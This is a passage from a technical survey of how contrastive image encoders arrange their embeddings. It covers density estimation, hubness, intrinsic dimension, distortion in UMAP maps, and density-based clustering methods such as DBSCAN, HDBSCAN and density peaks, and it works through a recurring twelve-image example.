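Under Wang and Isola's theorem, the ideal spread is even at every temperature τ. Temperature matters because real encoders fall short of this ideal. The looser, more clustered arrangement that Wang and Liu saw at a higher temperature on CIFAR-10 also appeared on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A network trained with the limiting loss for τ near zero, which ignores all negatives except the most similar one, learned nothing useful. Training with the limiting loss for very large τ produced clearly worse vectors than ordinary training.

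Wang and Liu call the trade-off between these extremes the uniformity–tolerance dilemma. An even spread makes images easier to tell apart, but it separates images that show the same kind of thing. A low temperature pushes hardest on the nearest neighbours, so it counteracts the pull of overlapping views.

The choice of positive pairs determines which groups can form. In the twelve-image example, a random crop may contain only grass, and such a crop could come from any of the four images of dogs on grass or from the sheep image. Random cropping therefore pulls these five images together but does little to pull the dog on the sofa towards them. If an engineer always cropped around the animal, the grass would no longer connect the sheep to the dogs. CLIP can also link images through their captions. If a photograph of a dog on a sofa and one of a dog in a garden both have the caption "my dog",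 training pulls both towards the same text vector, although CLIP's image and text vectors as a whole remain some distance apart.

### Locally dense but not globally dense

In *How does Contrastive Learning Organize Images?*, Zhang, Lu and Xuan (2023) examined which images end up as neighbours. They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and the deeper ResNet101) and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, once with a contrastive method and once with class labels. All six encoders returned 512 numbers per image.

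Their first measure, the Class Homogeneity Index, is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours by cosine similarity that belong to its own class, averaged over all images. Randomly chosen neighbours would give an index of about 0.1, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size.

| Neighbours counted (k) | ResNet18, contrastive | ResNet101, contrastive | Transformer, contrastive | ResNet18, supervised | ResNet101, supervised | Transformer, supervised |
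|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.873 | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.876 | 0.866 | 0.847 | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.805 | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| 500 | 0.779 | 0.795 | 0.668 | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.988 |
| 1,000 | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.527 | 0.966 | 0.961 | 0.988 |

Under supervised training the index hardly changes with k, as expected, because the encoders were trained on the same labels that the index counts. Under contrastive training the nearest neighbour usually belongs to the same class, but the share of same-class neighbours falls steadily as k increases. It falls furthest for the transformer, to little more than half. Zhang, Lu and Xuan suggest that the transformer's weaker inductive bias may be the reason.

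They describe the contrastive classes as locally dense but not globally dense. For example, dogs might form three tight clumps of four, alternating around a circle with three clumps of four cars. A dog's three nearest neighbours are all dogs, so the index is 1 at k = 3. Its next eight neighbours are the cars on either side, so at k = 11 the index drops to 3/11, or about 0.27, because the dogs are split among several regions.

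Visual similarity seems to determine which images share a dense region. In the contrastive ResNet18, the most similar pair from different classes was a bird and an aeroplane, both dark shapes against a blue sky. The least similar pairs within a class differed in colour, shape and viewpoint. The supervised encoders separated similar-looking images from different classes and grouped different-looking images from the same class.

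The second measure, Relative Local Density, takes three steps. First it converts distances into similarities, S, by dividing each distance by the average distance and by the square root of the number of coordinates, and changing the sign. Then it turns the similarities into link weights,

$$A_{ij} = \frac{n^{2}\exp(S_{ij}/T)^{2}}{\sum_{k}\exp(S_{ik}/T)^{2}\;\sum_{k}\exp(S_{kj}/T)^{2}}$$

where n is the number of images and a lower T gives more weight to close neighbours. The final score is the graph's modularity, the share of total link weight that falls within classes minus the share expected if links ignored class. Zhang, Lu and Xuan compared it with the Calinski–Harabasz score, which divides the spread between class centres by the spread within classes and so rewards compact, well-separated classes.

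During supervised training, the Calinski–Harabasz score rose along with the accuracy of a linear classifier. During contrastive training, the score stayed nearly constant and correlated negatively with accuracy. Relative Local Density correlated positively with accuracy under both kinds of training within a single architecture.

Despite its name, this measure reveals little about density. Both it and the homogeneity index depend on class labels, so even points spaced perfectly evenly around a circle could get a high homogeneity score if all the dogs were on one arc. The printed formula is also not very local. With 512 coordinates and the study's value of T = 0.1, an exact duplicate has only about 2.4 times the weight of a pair at average distance, before the division by the sums. The study does establish that neighbours tend to share a class and that this tendency weakens with distance. Measuring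 how tightly the vectors are packed requires a density estimator.

If classes consist of scattered clumps, a classifier that uses an image's neighbours might do better than a linear one, which can only draw straight boundaries. Zhang, Lu and Xuan tried a graph convolutional network, which predicts an image's label from the labels around it. Their abstract reports a gain in accuracy, but the linear classifier was better for ResNet18. For ResNet101 and the transformer, the graph classifier was slightly more accurate at most stages of training.

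### Newer theory and other kinds of repulsion

That study covered six encoders and one set of small photographs. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, approach the same question through theory. They compare a common form of the contrastive loss with a supervised version that leaves images of the anchor's own class out of the negatives. For C equally large classes, the ordinary loss exceeds the supervised one by at most

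$$\log\left(1 + \frac{e^{2}}{C-1}\right)$$

which is 0.60 for ten classes and 0.007 for a thousand. With many classes, only a small fraction of the negatives are false ones, so removing them hardly changes the loss. They also proved that the supervised version is at its minimum when every class collapses to a single point and the class points are equally far apart. If ordinary contrastive training approximated that solution, it would produce one extremely dense region per class.

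The theorem does not show that contrastive training produces dense regions that correspond to human concepts. Luthra and colleagues note that the bound applies to any labelling with classes of the same size. This includes random labels, so the bound cannot explain why photographs of dogs gather rather than some random selection of photographs. The bound also leaves out the temperature, τ. Its factor of e² is the largest possible ratio between two terms in the loss when τ = 1. At τ = 0.1 that ratio is e²⁰, nearly half a billion, and the same argument gives no useful limit.

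A linear classifier can succeed on classes that are not compact, and a second result in the paper helps to explain why. Luthra and colleagues give a bound on the classifier's error that depends mainly on how much a class varies along the line between its centre and another class's centre, relative to the distance between the two centres. Variation in other directions matters less, and its effect shrinks as the number of labelled examples grows. A class can therefore be long, or scattered over several clumps, and still be easy to separate from the others, so high linear accuracy is poor evidence that a concept occupies one dense region.

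*Adaptive and Multi-scale Affinity Alignment for Hierarchical Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Li and Ding, 2025) changes which pairs push each other apart. The method starts with ordinary contrastive training, then divides the sphere into regions at several scales, each containing all the vectors within a given angle of a central one. A local version of the loss draws both partners and negatives from the same region, so at a fine scale the encoder compares jackets with T-shirts rather than with trousers. The regions where the vectors fit worst get the most weight. On DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs, accuracy rose from 70.3 per cent with SimCLR to 75.8, and the measured variance within classes fell from 0.134 to 0.091. When the negatives came from the whole space instead, accuracy dropped to 67.3.

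Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026), in *Hypersolid*, give up the goal of an even spread. Their method aligns the views of each image with a shared target and adds a repulsion term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{repulsion}} = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\frac{\max(0,\ \cos(z_i,z_j)-0.9)}{0.1}\right]$$

where the average runs over all pairs of vectors in a batch, including two views of the same image. The term is zero for any pair with a cosine similarity below 0.9, which means more than about 26 degrees apart. Beyond that distance, the loss no longer pushes vectors away from each other. They also describe a related method called CLAMP, which is based on packing. CLAMP treats the views of one image as a small surface, shrinks it, and penalises overlaps between the surfaces of different images.

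On ImageNet, Hypersolid produced much clearer clusters than SimCLR. Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo ran HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups separated by sparse gaps, and found 530 clusters among Hypersolid's vectors but only 2 among SimCLR's. The clusters' agreement with the 1,000 class labels, measured by normalised mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 for Hypersolid and 0.01 for SimCLR. Hypersolid's clearer clusters came with lower accuracy under a linear classifier, 55.6 per cent against 62.0 for SimCLR. Most of the large-scale results come from single training runs, and the SimCLR encoder was a public one trained with a different batch size.

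SimCLR tended to place images of the same class close together. When k-means was set to divide its vectors into 1,000 groups, agreement with the labels was 0.60, not far below Hypersolid's 0.70. But the vectors lacked the sparse gaps that HDBSCAN needs to separate groups.

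## Measuring density in high dimensions

Researchers estimate the density of the population from which a set of vectors was sampled. The sample itself has no density in the strict sense, because its vectors are points without volume and the space between them is empty. The population's density is how many vectors a small region would hold, relative to its volume, if someone kept collecting inputs. The estimate depends on how wide the region is and, in a space of several hundred dimensions, it also depends heavily on how researchers compute volume.

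### Two estimators

The nearest-neighbour estimator, which Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry proposed in 1965, fixes a number of neighbours k and measures how far one must go to find them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-Dens*, give it as

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k(x)^d}, \qquad V_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

where r_k(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, n is the number of other vectors, and d is the number of dimensions. V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The estimate is the share of the vectors inside the ball that just reaches the k-th neighbour, divided by the volume of that ball.

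The twelve images of the earlier example lie on a circle, so d = 1 and V₁ = 2. With k = 2, the dog image at 14 degrees has neighbours at 12 and 17, so its radius is 3 degrees and its density is 2/(11 × 2 × 3), or 0.030 per degree. The image of the dog on the sofa, at 55 degrees, has its nearest neighbours at 19 and 17, so its radius is 38 degrees and its density is 0.0024. The region around the first image is therefore about 12.7 times as dense. At k = 5 the difference nearly disappears. The group on grass has only five members, so the fifth neighbour of the image at 14 degrees is the sofa image, 41 degrees away. The sofa image has a radius of 45 degrees, and the ratio of the densities drops to 1.1.

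A kernel estimator fixes the width instead. It places a small bump over every vector and adds up the bumps. On a sphere the usual bump is the von Mises–Fisher kernel, the counterpart of a bell curve:

$$\hat f(u) = \frac{C_d(\kappa)}{n}\sum_{i} \exp(\kappa\, u^{\top} z_i)$$

Here u and the vectors zᵢ have length 1, so their dot product is a cosine similarity. The constant C_d(κ) makes the total probability 1, and a larger κ makes the bumps narrower. If each image's own bump is left out, the region at 14 degrees is 6.5 times as dense as the one at 55 degrees for κ = 10, and more than 500 million times as dense for κ = 100. The two images rank in the same order for both values of κ, but the ratio of their densities means little without the value of κ.

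Contrastive training computes nearly the same sum. The denominator of the InfoNCE loss adds up exp(sim/τ), which is this kernel with κ = 1/τ. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) shows the kernel average inside the loss when the number of negatives is unlimited. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) calls the term a Parzen window estimate, which is another name for a kernel estimate. Training thus pushes down the estimated density at the vectors' own positions, and the temperature sets the scale of that estimate.

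In *Fuzzy Granule Density-Based Outlier Detection with Multi-Scale Granular Balls*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2025) use a similar measure from granular computing. They add up an item's similarity to every item, including itself, and divide by the number of items. For one numerical attribute, similarity is 1 minus the difference, or 0 if the difference exceeds a cut-off. If we divide the angles by 360 and set the cut-off at 10 degrees, the dog at 14 scores 0.41 and the sofa dog scores 0.08. With several attributes, they take the lowest similarity, so two items have zero similarity if they differ by more than the cut-off in even one coordinate. This is reasonable for a table with a dozen columns, but with 768 coordinates, almost any two vectors are likely to differ by that much in at least one.

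### Distances that look alike

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to a right angle. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) explain why, using vectors whose d coordinates are independent standard normal numbers. The dot product of two such vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation √d, and each squared length is close to d, so the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.044 for d = 512. In 512 dimensions, about 95 per cent of random pairs on the unit sphere are between 1.35 and 1.48 apart. Even the nearest of a million random vectors would typically be 1.25 away from a given vector, compared with an average of 1.41.

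An encoder should place two photographs of beagles much closer together than two random vectors, but unrelated vectors can still dominate a kernel estimate because there are so many of them. For example, with κ = 10 in 512 dimensions, a point might have a clump of a hundred neighbours at a cosine of 0.9, along with a million unrelated vectors. Each neighbour adds e⁹, or about 8,100, to the sum, so the clump adds 810,000. The unrelated vectors add only about 1.1 each, but their total is 1.1 million. The clump therefore raises the estimate by roughly three-quarters, which is hardly enough to identify it as dense. A much narrower kernel makes the clump easy to detect, but it also produces a separate peak at every isolated vector.

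Nearest neighbours also have a defect, called hubness. A few vectors appear in the neighbour lists of very many others, and many vectors appear in none. The effect is mild in the twelve-image example. With k = 2, each image appears in two other images' lists on average, but the dog at 14 degrees and the car at 105 degrees appear in four each, while the soup and the dog on the sofa appear in none.

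Salvy and colleagues measured hubness with k = 5 in four image encoders and in CLAP, a contrastive encoder for audio and text. The most popular 1 per cent of items appeared in nearest-neighbour lists 4.4 to 16.6 times as often as the average item, and 9 to 31 per cent of items appeared in none. Without hubness, they would expect a ratio slightly above 2 and a share below 1 per cent. CLAP was among the least affected, with a ratio of 4.9 and a share of 9 per cent. Hubs also occur between modalities. *NeighborRetr* (2025) counted how often each image appeared in the top 15 results for text queries and found many that seldom or never did.

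High dimension alone does not produce hubs, since vectors spread evenly over a sphere have none. Salvy and colleagues adopt the explanation that an item's nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction of rising density, so items in dense places appear in the neighbour lists of items in the sparser places around them. In a Gaussian cloud, for instance, vectors slightly nearer the centre are slightly nearer to all the others. Scaling real vectors to length 1 helped only partly, lowering the average figure for the top 1 per cent from 8.8 to 6.0.

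The ICDM method removed nearly all of the hubness by repeatedly rescaling distances until every item had the same average distance to its neighbours. This makes neighbour lists more reliable, but it also evens out the differences in density that a search for granules depends on. A sensible approach would be to use the corrected distances to find neighbours and the original distances to measure density.

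### Intrinsic dimension

The exponent d in the nearest-neighbour formula magnifies small differences in radius. If one vector's radius is 10 per cent larger than another's, their estimated densities differ by a factor of 1.1 to the power d. This factor is 2.6 in 10 dimensions and about 10²¹ in 512, which is a larger ratio than any sample could support.

The volume in the density formula should be computed in d dimensions, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally, and it is usually smaller than the length of the vectors. For example, photographs taken while walking around a statue vary only in viewing angle, so their intrinsic dimension is one, however many numbers the encoder returns for each.

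One can estimate it from the same neighbour distances. Salvy and colleagues rearrange the density formula to give the radius,

$$r_k(x) = \left(\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,\hat f(x)}\right)^{1/d}$$

If density is roughly constant around x, the radius grows in proportion to k to the power 1/d. Comparing two neighbour counts cancels everything else and leaves

$$d \approx \frac{\log(k_2/k_1)}{\log(r_{k_2}/r_{k_1})}$$

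Suppose going from 10 neighbours to 20 increases the radius by 7.2 per cent. Then d = log 2 / log 1.072, which is about 10. If the data filled 512 dimensions, the radius would grow by only 0.14 per cent.

A single vector gives a noisy estimate, so in practice one averages over many. The assumption of constant density also fails at the edge of a group. For the dog at 14 degrees, the radius grows from 3 to 5 between the second and fourth neighbours, which gives d = 1.4, not far from the true value of 1. Between the fourth and fifth neighbours, the radius grows from 5 to 41, which gives d = 0.1.

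Vectors can be ranked by density without knowing d. The logarithm of the estimated density is a constant minus d times the logarithm of the radius, so the vectors with the smallest radii have the highest estimated density. Wang and colleagues therefore use the negative log radius as their measure. Hartigan's tree of clusters depends only on the ranking, so it does not require d either. Ranking by radius fails when the intrinsic dimension differs between regions, as it may if one group of photographs varies only in viewpoint and another in viewpoint, lighting and subject.

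### What else changes the density

A region looks dense when its subject appears often in the dataset, as with the fifty extra pictures of dogs on sofas. If someone adds enough photographs to a region to multiply their number by ten without changing its extent, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour shrinks by about 21 per cent at an intrinsic dimension of 10.

Wang and colleagues give the same warning about cells, which biologists map by their gene activity. The sampling method determines which cells enter the data, and separating a tissue into single cells can alter their gene activity before measurement. Wang and colleagues treat the result as the density of the observed sample, not as an estimate of how common each cell type is in the body. For photographs, drawing equal numbers from each source would remove some of the imbalance, but someone would still have to decide what counts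 as a source.

Frequency in the training data may have the opposite effect. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, note that frequent concepts produce more false negatives, which contrastive training pushes apart. They also propose conformity, the average cosine similarity between an item and all the others. For unit-length embeddings, this takes little computation, because an item's average dot product with the others equals its dot product with their mean. But conformity measures how typical an item is of the whole collection, so a tight cluster of unusual images would have low conformity despite its high local density.

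The choice of layer also matters, as with the rotated photographs in SimCLR, but there is little evidence on this. Even the large collection by Pandolfo and colleagues includes only one layer per model.

Their collection does show that density levels in one encoder do not apply to another. In a regression across models, pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet spread the vectors out and raised their effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for much of the variation. Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset had the opposite effects. Larger models also had wider embedding spaces. A density threshold that finds tight groups in one model could therefore find none in a larger one.

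Normalisation changes some distances more than others. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the beagle's original vector is 5.4 from the poodle's and 7.1 from the lorry's. The two dogs' vectors look like a close pair only once they have equal lengths.

### Density in two-dimensional maps

Most people look for clusters in a latent space by plotting it with t-SNE or UMAP, two programs that place high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours stay together. A tight, dark island in a UMAP plot may not be a dense region, because UMAP discards density at an early step. Poorna and Cicerone (2026), in *ScaleMAP*, explain that it divides each point's distances to its neighbours by a local width, chosen so that every point has a comparable number of effective neighbours. UMAP's later steps therefore treat a point with near neighbours much like a point with distant ones. In one of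 their demonstrations, three round clouds had the same number of points but different spreads, and UMAP drew them all the same size.

Wang and colleagues tested how well such maps preserve density on nine datasets. For each point, they computed the mean distance to its nearest neighbours in the original data and in the map. They then took the rank correlation between the two distances across points. A correlation of 1 would mean that the map preserves the order of these distances exactly.

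| Data | t-SNE | UMAP | densMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.76 |
| NG20 (text) | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| HCL (human cells) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Mean of all nine datasets | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

On MNIST, a linear classifier given only the two coordinates of a UMAP map was right 96 per cent of the time, the best result of the seven methods tested. But UMAP's density correlation was slightly negative, so clean separation on a map is not evidence that the map shows density correctly. Poorna and Cicerone found the same weakness on seven datasets using a different score, the share of variation in log radius that a straight-line fit explains. UMAP scored between 0.00 and 0.20, while densMAP, a variant that penalises density distortion, scored between 0.54 and 0.68. None of their datasets came from a contrastive encoder, but the step that discards density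 works the same way whatever the vectors represent.

The density-preserving variants have drawbacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, densMAP placed 3.48 per cent of points away from all of their hundred original neighbours, compared with 0.11 per cent for UMAP. *DR-SNE* (2026) notes that densMAP rewards correlation between log radii, which can be perfect even if the map shrinks every difference in log radius by the same factor. Halving those differences would make the sofa dog's radius look 3.6 times that of the dog on grass, instead of 12.7 times. Maps are still useful for choosing which regions to examine, but density has to be measured on the original vectors.

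### Whether an encoder learns how common its inputs are

The density of vectors in latent space differs from the density of the data, which is how common an input of a given kind is. Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* that a well-trained encoder learns the density of the data by spreading its vectors evenly. Suppose three-quarters of all inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the rest are between 1 and 2, and the encoder must spread them evenly over a line of length 1. It has to map the first interval to a length of 0.75 and the second to a length of 0.25. The first interval, where the data are three times as dense, is stretched three times as much, so one can recover the density of the data from the stretching.

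For a real encoder, the Jacobian matrix describes the stretching by recording how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Balestriero and colleagues add up the logarithms of its singular values, which measure the stretch in each direction, and call the total the JEPA-SCORE. A high score indicates a common kind of input. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) notes that the score takes a lot of computation. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and an encoder with 1,024 outputs, the matrix has about 154 million entries.

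The name comes from joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict the vector of one view from the vector of another. As Balestriero and colleagues use the term, it includes contrastive methods (SimCLR, MoCo and CLIP), methods that control the variances and correlations of the outputs (VICReg and W-MSE), and methods in which one network learns to match another (DINO and I-JEPA). Their experiments on pretrained models cover only DINOv2, two versions of I-JEPA, and MetaCLIP, which is the only contrastive model of the four.

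On artificial data with a known density, the correlation between the score and the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. The true density of real photographs is unknown, so the evidence for them is indirect. Pictures of galaxies, for example, scored much lower than ImageNet pictures.

The theory assumes that the vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, which in many dimensions is almost the same as the even spread of Wang and Isola's ideal encoder. Under this assumption, a common subject would take up more of the space without being more crowded, and the JEPA-SCORE would not detect the dense regions that real encoders have. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) describes newer methods that impose a distribution directly. LeJEPA trains towards a Gaussian and SPHERE-JEPA towards an even spread on the sphere, so the overall shape of their latent spaces is partly the designer's choice.

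Measurements of how close encoders' embeddings are to Gaussian conflict. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (2026) reports that contrastive features fit a Gaussian almost exactly in tests with artificial data, CIFAR-10 and pretrained models. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports a distance from a standard Gaussian of 0.47 for DINOv2, compared with 0.00003 for a true Gaussian sample. Some of the difference may arise because DINOv2 is not a purely contrastive model, but it is among the models Balestriero and colleagues used to test their score.

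Embeddings can lie in dense regions even if a bell curve fits each coordinate or direction well. For example, if 1,000 classes were each packed into a tiny clump, and the clumps were placed at random on a sphere in 512 dimensions, every coordinate would very nearly follow a bell curve across the whole dataset. Finding the clumps requires measuring distances between whole vectors.

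## Drawing the boundaries of regions

A density estimate gives each vector a number. Defining regions also requires a rule for which vectors belong together and which belong to no region. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, distinguish clustering, which may leave points out, from partitioning, which must assign every point to a group. Much of the software people use to find concepts in latent space does partitioning, so it returns regions whether or not the space has dense ones.

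### DBSCAN

DBSCAN takes a set of vectors, a radius and a minimum number of points. A vector is a core point if at least the minimum number of vectors, including itself, lie within the radius of it. Two core points belong to the same region if they are within the radius of each other, or if a chain of core points connects them, each within the radius of the next. Any other vector within the radius of a core point joins that point's region as a border point. The remaining vectors are noise. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) describes a stricter variant, DBSCAN\*, which treats border points as noise too.

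With a minimum of three points, the twelve images of the running example give these results:

| Radius | Regions | What the members share | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | images at 10, 12 and 14° | dogs on grass | nine images |
| 5° | five images on grass; four cars | animals on grass; cars | sofa dog, bicycle, soup |
| 50° | eleven images | nothing narrower than "animal or vehicle" | soup |

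With a radius of 2.5 degrees, only the dog at 12 degrees has two neighbours, so it is the only core point and the dogs at 10 and 14 are border points. DBSCAN\* would keep only the dog at 12. At a radius of 5 degrees, the region also includes the sheep, so "dog" is no longer an accurate name for it. A report of a granule must therefore include the radius and the minimum count, and preferably the range of radii that gives the same regions. Here, any radius from 3 degrees to just under 36 gives the same two regions, but the region of three dogs exists only at radii below 3 degrees.

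A single radius works badly when some regions are denser than others. Suppose two dog breeds form tight groups 4 degrees apart, while photographs of lorries lie 10 degrees from one another. A radius large enough to connect the lorries also merges the breeds. The radius is also harder to choose when the intrinsic dimension is higher, because a slight increase then takes in many more points.

### HDBSCAN

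HDBSCAN tries every radius. For each vector it computes the core distance κ, the smallest radius at which that vector would be a core point. It then replaces the ordinary distance d between two vectors with the mutual reachability distance,

$$d_{\text{mreach}}(a,b) = \max\{\kappa(a),\ \kappa(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

which pushes isolated vectors away from everything else. Joining vectors in order of this distance produces a tree, and cutting the tree at one radius gives back the DBSCAN\* regions for that radius.

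In the example, again with a minimum of three, the dog on the sofa is 36 degrees from its nearest neighbour but has a core distance of 38, so it joins the images on grass at 38. The bicycle has a core distance of 45, so it cannot join the cars below 45 degrees, and by then the cars have merged with the animals. The group of vehicles that Hartigan's tree contained for gaps of 42 to 45 degrees therefore disappears.

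A tree over a million vectors has far too many branches to read. HDBSCAN prunes it with a minimum cluster size. Going down from the top, it counts a split as genuine only if at least two of the parts reach that size. Smaller parts simply drop out of their parent. Each remaining cluster C gets a stability score,

$$\sigma(C) = \sum_{x \in C} \big(\lambda_{\max,C}(x) - \lambda_{\min,C}(x)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\text{radius}}$$

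where λ_min is the value at which x first appears in C and λ_max the value at which it drops out. HDBSCAN then chooses the set of non-overlapping clusters with the highest total.

With a minimum cluster size of three, the soup drops out below 122 degrees. Just below 45 degrees, the remaining images split into six animals, four cars and the bicycle, which is too small to count as a cluster. The sofa dog leaves the animal cluster below 38 degrees, the dog at 19 degrees leaves below 5, and the dog at 10 degrees leaves below 4. The animal cluster ends below 3 degrees. Its stability is 1.34, compared with 0.71 for the cars and 0.25 for the cluster of all twelve images, so HDBSCAN selects the animals and the cars.

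The sofa dog belongs to the selected region, although it contributes only 0.004 to the score. HDBSCAN's boundary lies where a branch separates from the rest of the tree, which can be well outside the dense part. To keep only the dense part, a researcher can select the members that stay in the cluster up to a stated value of λ. The score adds up differences in λ, which ranks points by density, but density grows as λ to the power of the intrinsic dimension. Using actual densities in the score could therefore change which clusters are selected.

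Density-based clustering most often fails because the embeddings lack sparse gaps, as with the SimCLR vectors in which HDBSCAN found only two clusters. *REFACTOR-VLA* (2026), a study of robot motor programs, compares training with and without a contrastive loss on ten tasks. Without the loss, HDBSCAN merged several tasks into single dense regions, and its agreement with the task labels (normalised mutual information) was 0.18, against 0.48 for k-means on the same vectors. With the InfoNCE loss, HDBSCAN found exactly ten clusters, and both methods scored 0.86. The paper describes this training as supervised, so labels may have helped create the gaps.

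Many people reduce the dimensionality of the vectors with UMAP before clustering them. Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) tuned several clustering methods on vectors from pretrained image encoders, one of them contrastive, in *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*. For most methods, including HDBSCAN, the clusters matched class labels best after UMAP, and any number of dimensions from 5 to 200 worked about equally well. But UMAP evens out density, so a cluster found this way may not be dense in the encoder's original space.

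### Density peaks

Density-peak clustering uses local maxima of density as cluster centres. It assumes that a centre is denser than its neighbours and relatively far from any denser point (Jia, Zhang and Pedrycz, 2025, *LGBQPC*). Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser point.

If density depends on the distance to the second-nearest neighbour, the densest of the twelve images is the dog at 12 degrees. The cars at 103 and 105 tie for density. If the tie goes to the car at 103, its nearest denser image is the dog at 12, 91 degrees away, so this car becomes a second centre. The sofa dog then joins the dogs through the image at 19. The soup joins the cars through the bicycle, because the method in this basic form assigns every image to a group. The method also compares all pairs of points, so time and memory grow with the square of the number of points.

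Random variation in a sample creates small false peaks. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, remove them with a statistical test. They find the densest point on the border between two peaks, called the saddle point, and merge peak α with peak β if

$$\log \rho_\alpha - \log \rho_{\alpha\beta} < 2Z\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k+1)}}$$

where ρ_α is the density at the top of the peak, ρ_αβ the density at the saddle, k the number of neighbours in the density estimate and Z the required confidence. With k = 30 and Z = 1.6, a peak has to be about 3.2 times as dense as the saddle to survive. The saddles also give a hierarchy, since two peaks with a dense saddle between them are close relatives.

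### Peaks in the layers of a classifier

Doimo and colleagues applied this method to ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier, using 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes. At the input there were two large peaks, one containing roughly the light pictures and the other the dark ones. By layer 34 these had merged into one. By layer 97 there were again two large peaks, one containing mostly animals and the other mostly artefacts, and at layer 142 these two still held 97 per cent of the images.

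Over the next few layers the two peaks broke up. Layer 148 had peaks for insects, birds, ships and buildings, and near the output most peaks corresponded to single classes. The adjusted Rand index between the peaks and the 300 classes rose from 0 to 0.55. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, and is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. The saddles at the output still reflected family relationships, with mammals separated from other animals and the densest saddles between similar dog breeds.

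This is good evidence that one network can contain regions for "animal" and regions for "beagle" in different layers. But the network was trained on the same class labels that the study used for scoring, so peaks for single classes near the output are expected. The animal peak is more interesting because the labels did not include "animal", although animals and artefacts also differ in background and texture.

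Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), extends the analysis to Image GPT, which learned to predict pixels without labels. At about layer 20, 35 per cent of an image's 30 nearest neighbours came from its own class, nearly as many as at the output of AlexNet, a supervised classifier. Yet the adjusted Rand index was close to zero in every layer, because the images did not gather into one peak per class. Most medium-sized clusters did, however, consist almost entirely of animals or almost entirely of objects. Image GPT is not contrastive either, and the thesis does not show what a contrastive encoder's layers would look like.

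Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama and Mistral models 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and clustered the vectors of each prompt's last token. When the prompt included five solved examples, the peaks in the early layers of Llama 3 8B matched the subjects with an index of 0.82, and 75 of the 77 peaks drew more than 80 per cent of their members from one subject. Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27. However, the examples came from a pool of five per subject, so questions on one subject probably followed the same five examples, and some of the similarity may come from that shared text.

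In the later layers of the same models, the regions were more closely related to the answer. In the second half of Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning, four or five large clusters contained most of the questions, and over 90 per cent of the questions in each cluster had the same answer letter. A chemistry question could therefore be in a "chemistry" region in layer 4 and a "C" region in layer 25.

Doimo and colleagues also address the soup problem with a stricter membership rule, counting a point as reliably assigned only if its density exceeds that of the lowest saddle. In the early layers, about 60 per cent of the points met this rule when the prompt had examples, and about 20 per cent when it had none.

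### Splitting and merging balls

Most methods for granular balls work from the top down. Jia and colleagues start with one ball around the whole dataset, find the member farthest from its centre, then the member farthest from that one. These two become the seeds of two new balls, and every other member joins the nearer seed. Splitting continues until each ball holds fewer members than the cube root of the size of the dataset. A further check splits abnormal balls, which may contain outliers. The program then works back up the tree of splits and keeps a ball whole if it scores better than the best combination of its parts.

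Cutting the circle open at 0 degrees makes the soup and the dog at 10 degrees the first seeds, and the first split separates the soup and the bicycle from the other images. The second split separates the six animals from the cars, and another separates the dog on the sofa from the images on grass.

Adding up quality alone always favours single points. Under the earlier formula, in which a ball scores n · exp(−γR), the ball around the images on grass scores 2.60 at γ = 0.05, while five balls of one image each have radius zero and score 5 in total. Jia and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed penalty for every ball. Xia and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which a single ball can cover everything if there is no minimum quality.

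Some methods also merge balls that overlap. *Multi-view Granular-ball Contrastive Clustering* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a usual test for overlap, which compares the distance between two balls' centres with the sum of their radii, allowing a small margin. Merging can join a row of small balls into an elongated region that no single ball would fit.

Their own method feeds the balls back into contrastive training. It handles data with several "views", such as two sets of measurements of the same objects. In each view, k-means divides the vectors into small balls. The loss pulls the centres of two balls together if the balls overlap, or if they are in different views and have enough objects in common. It pushes other centres apart. This makes nearby items less likely to serve as false negatives.

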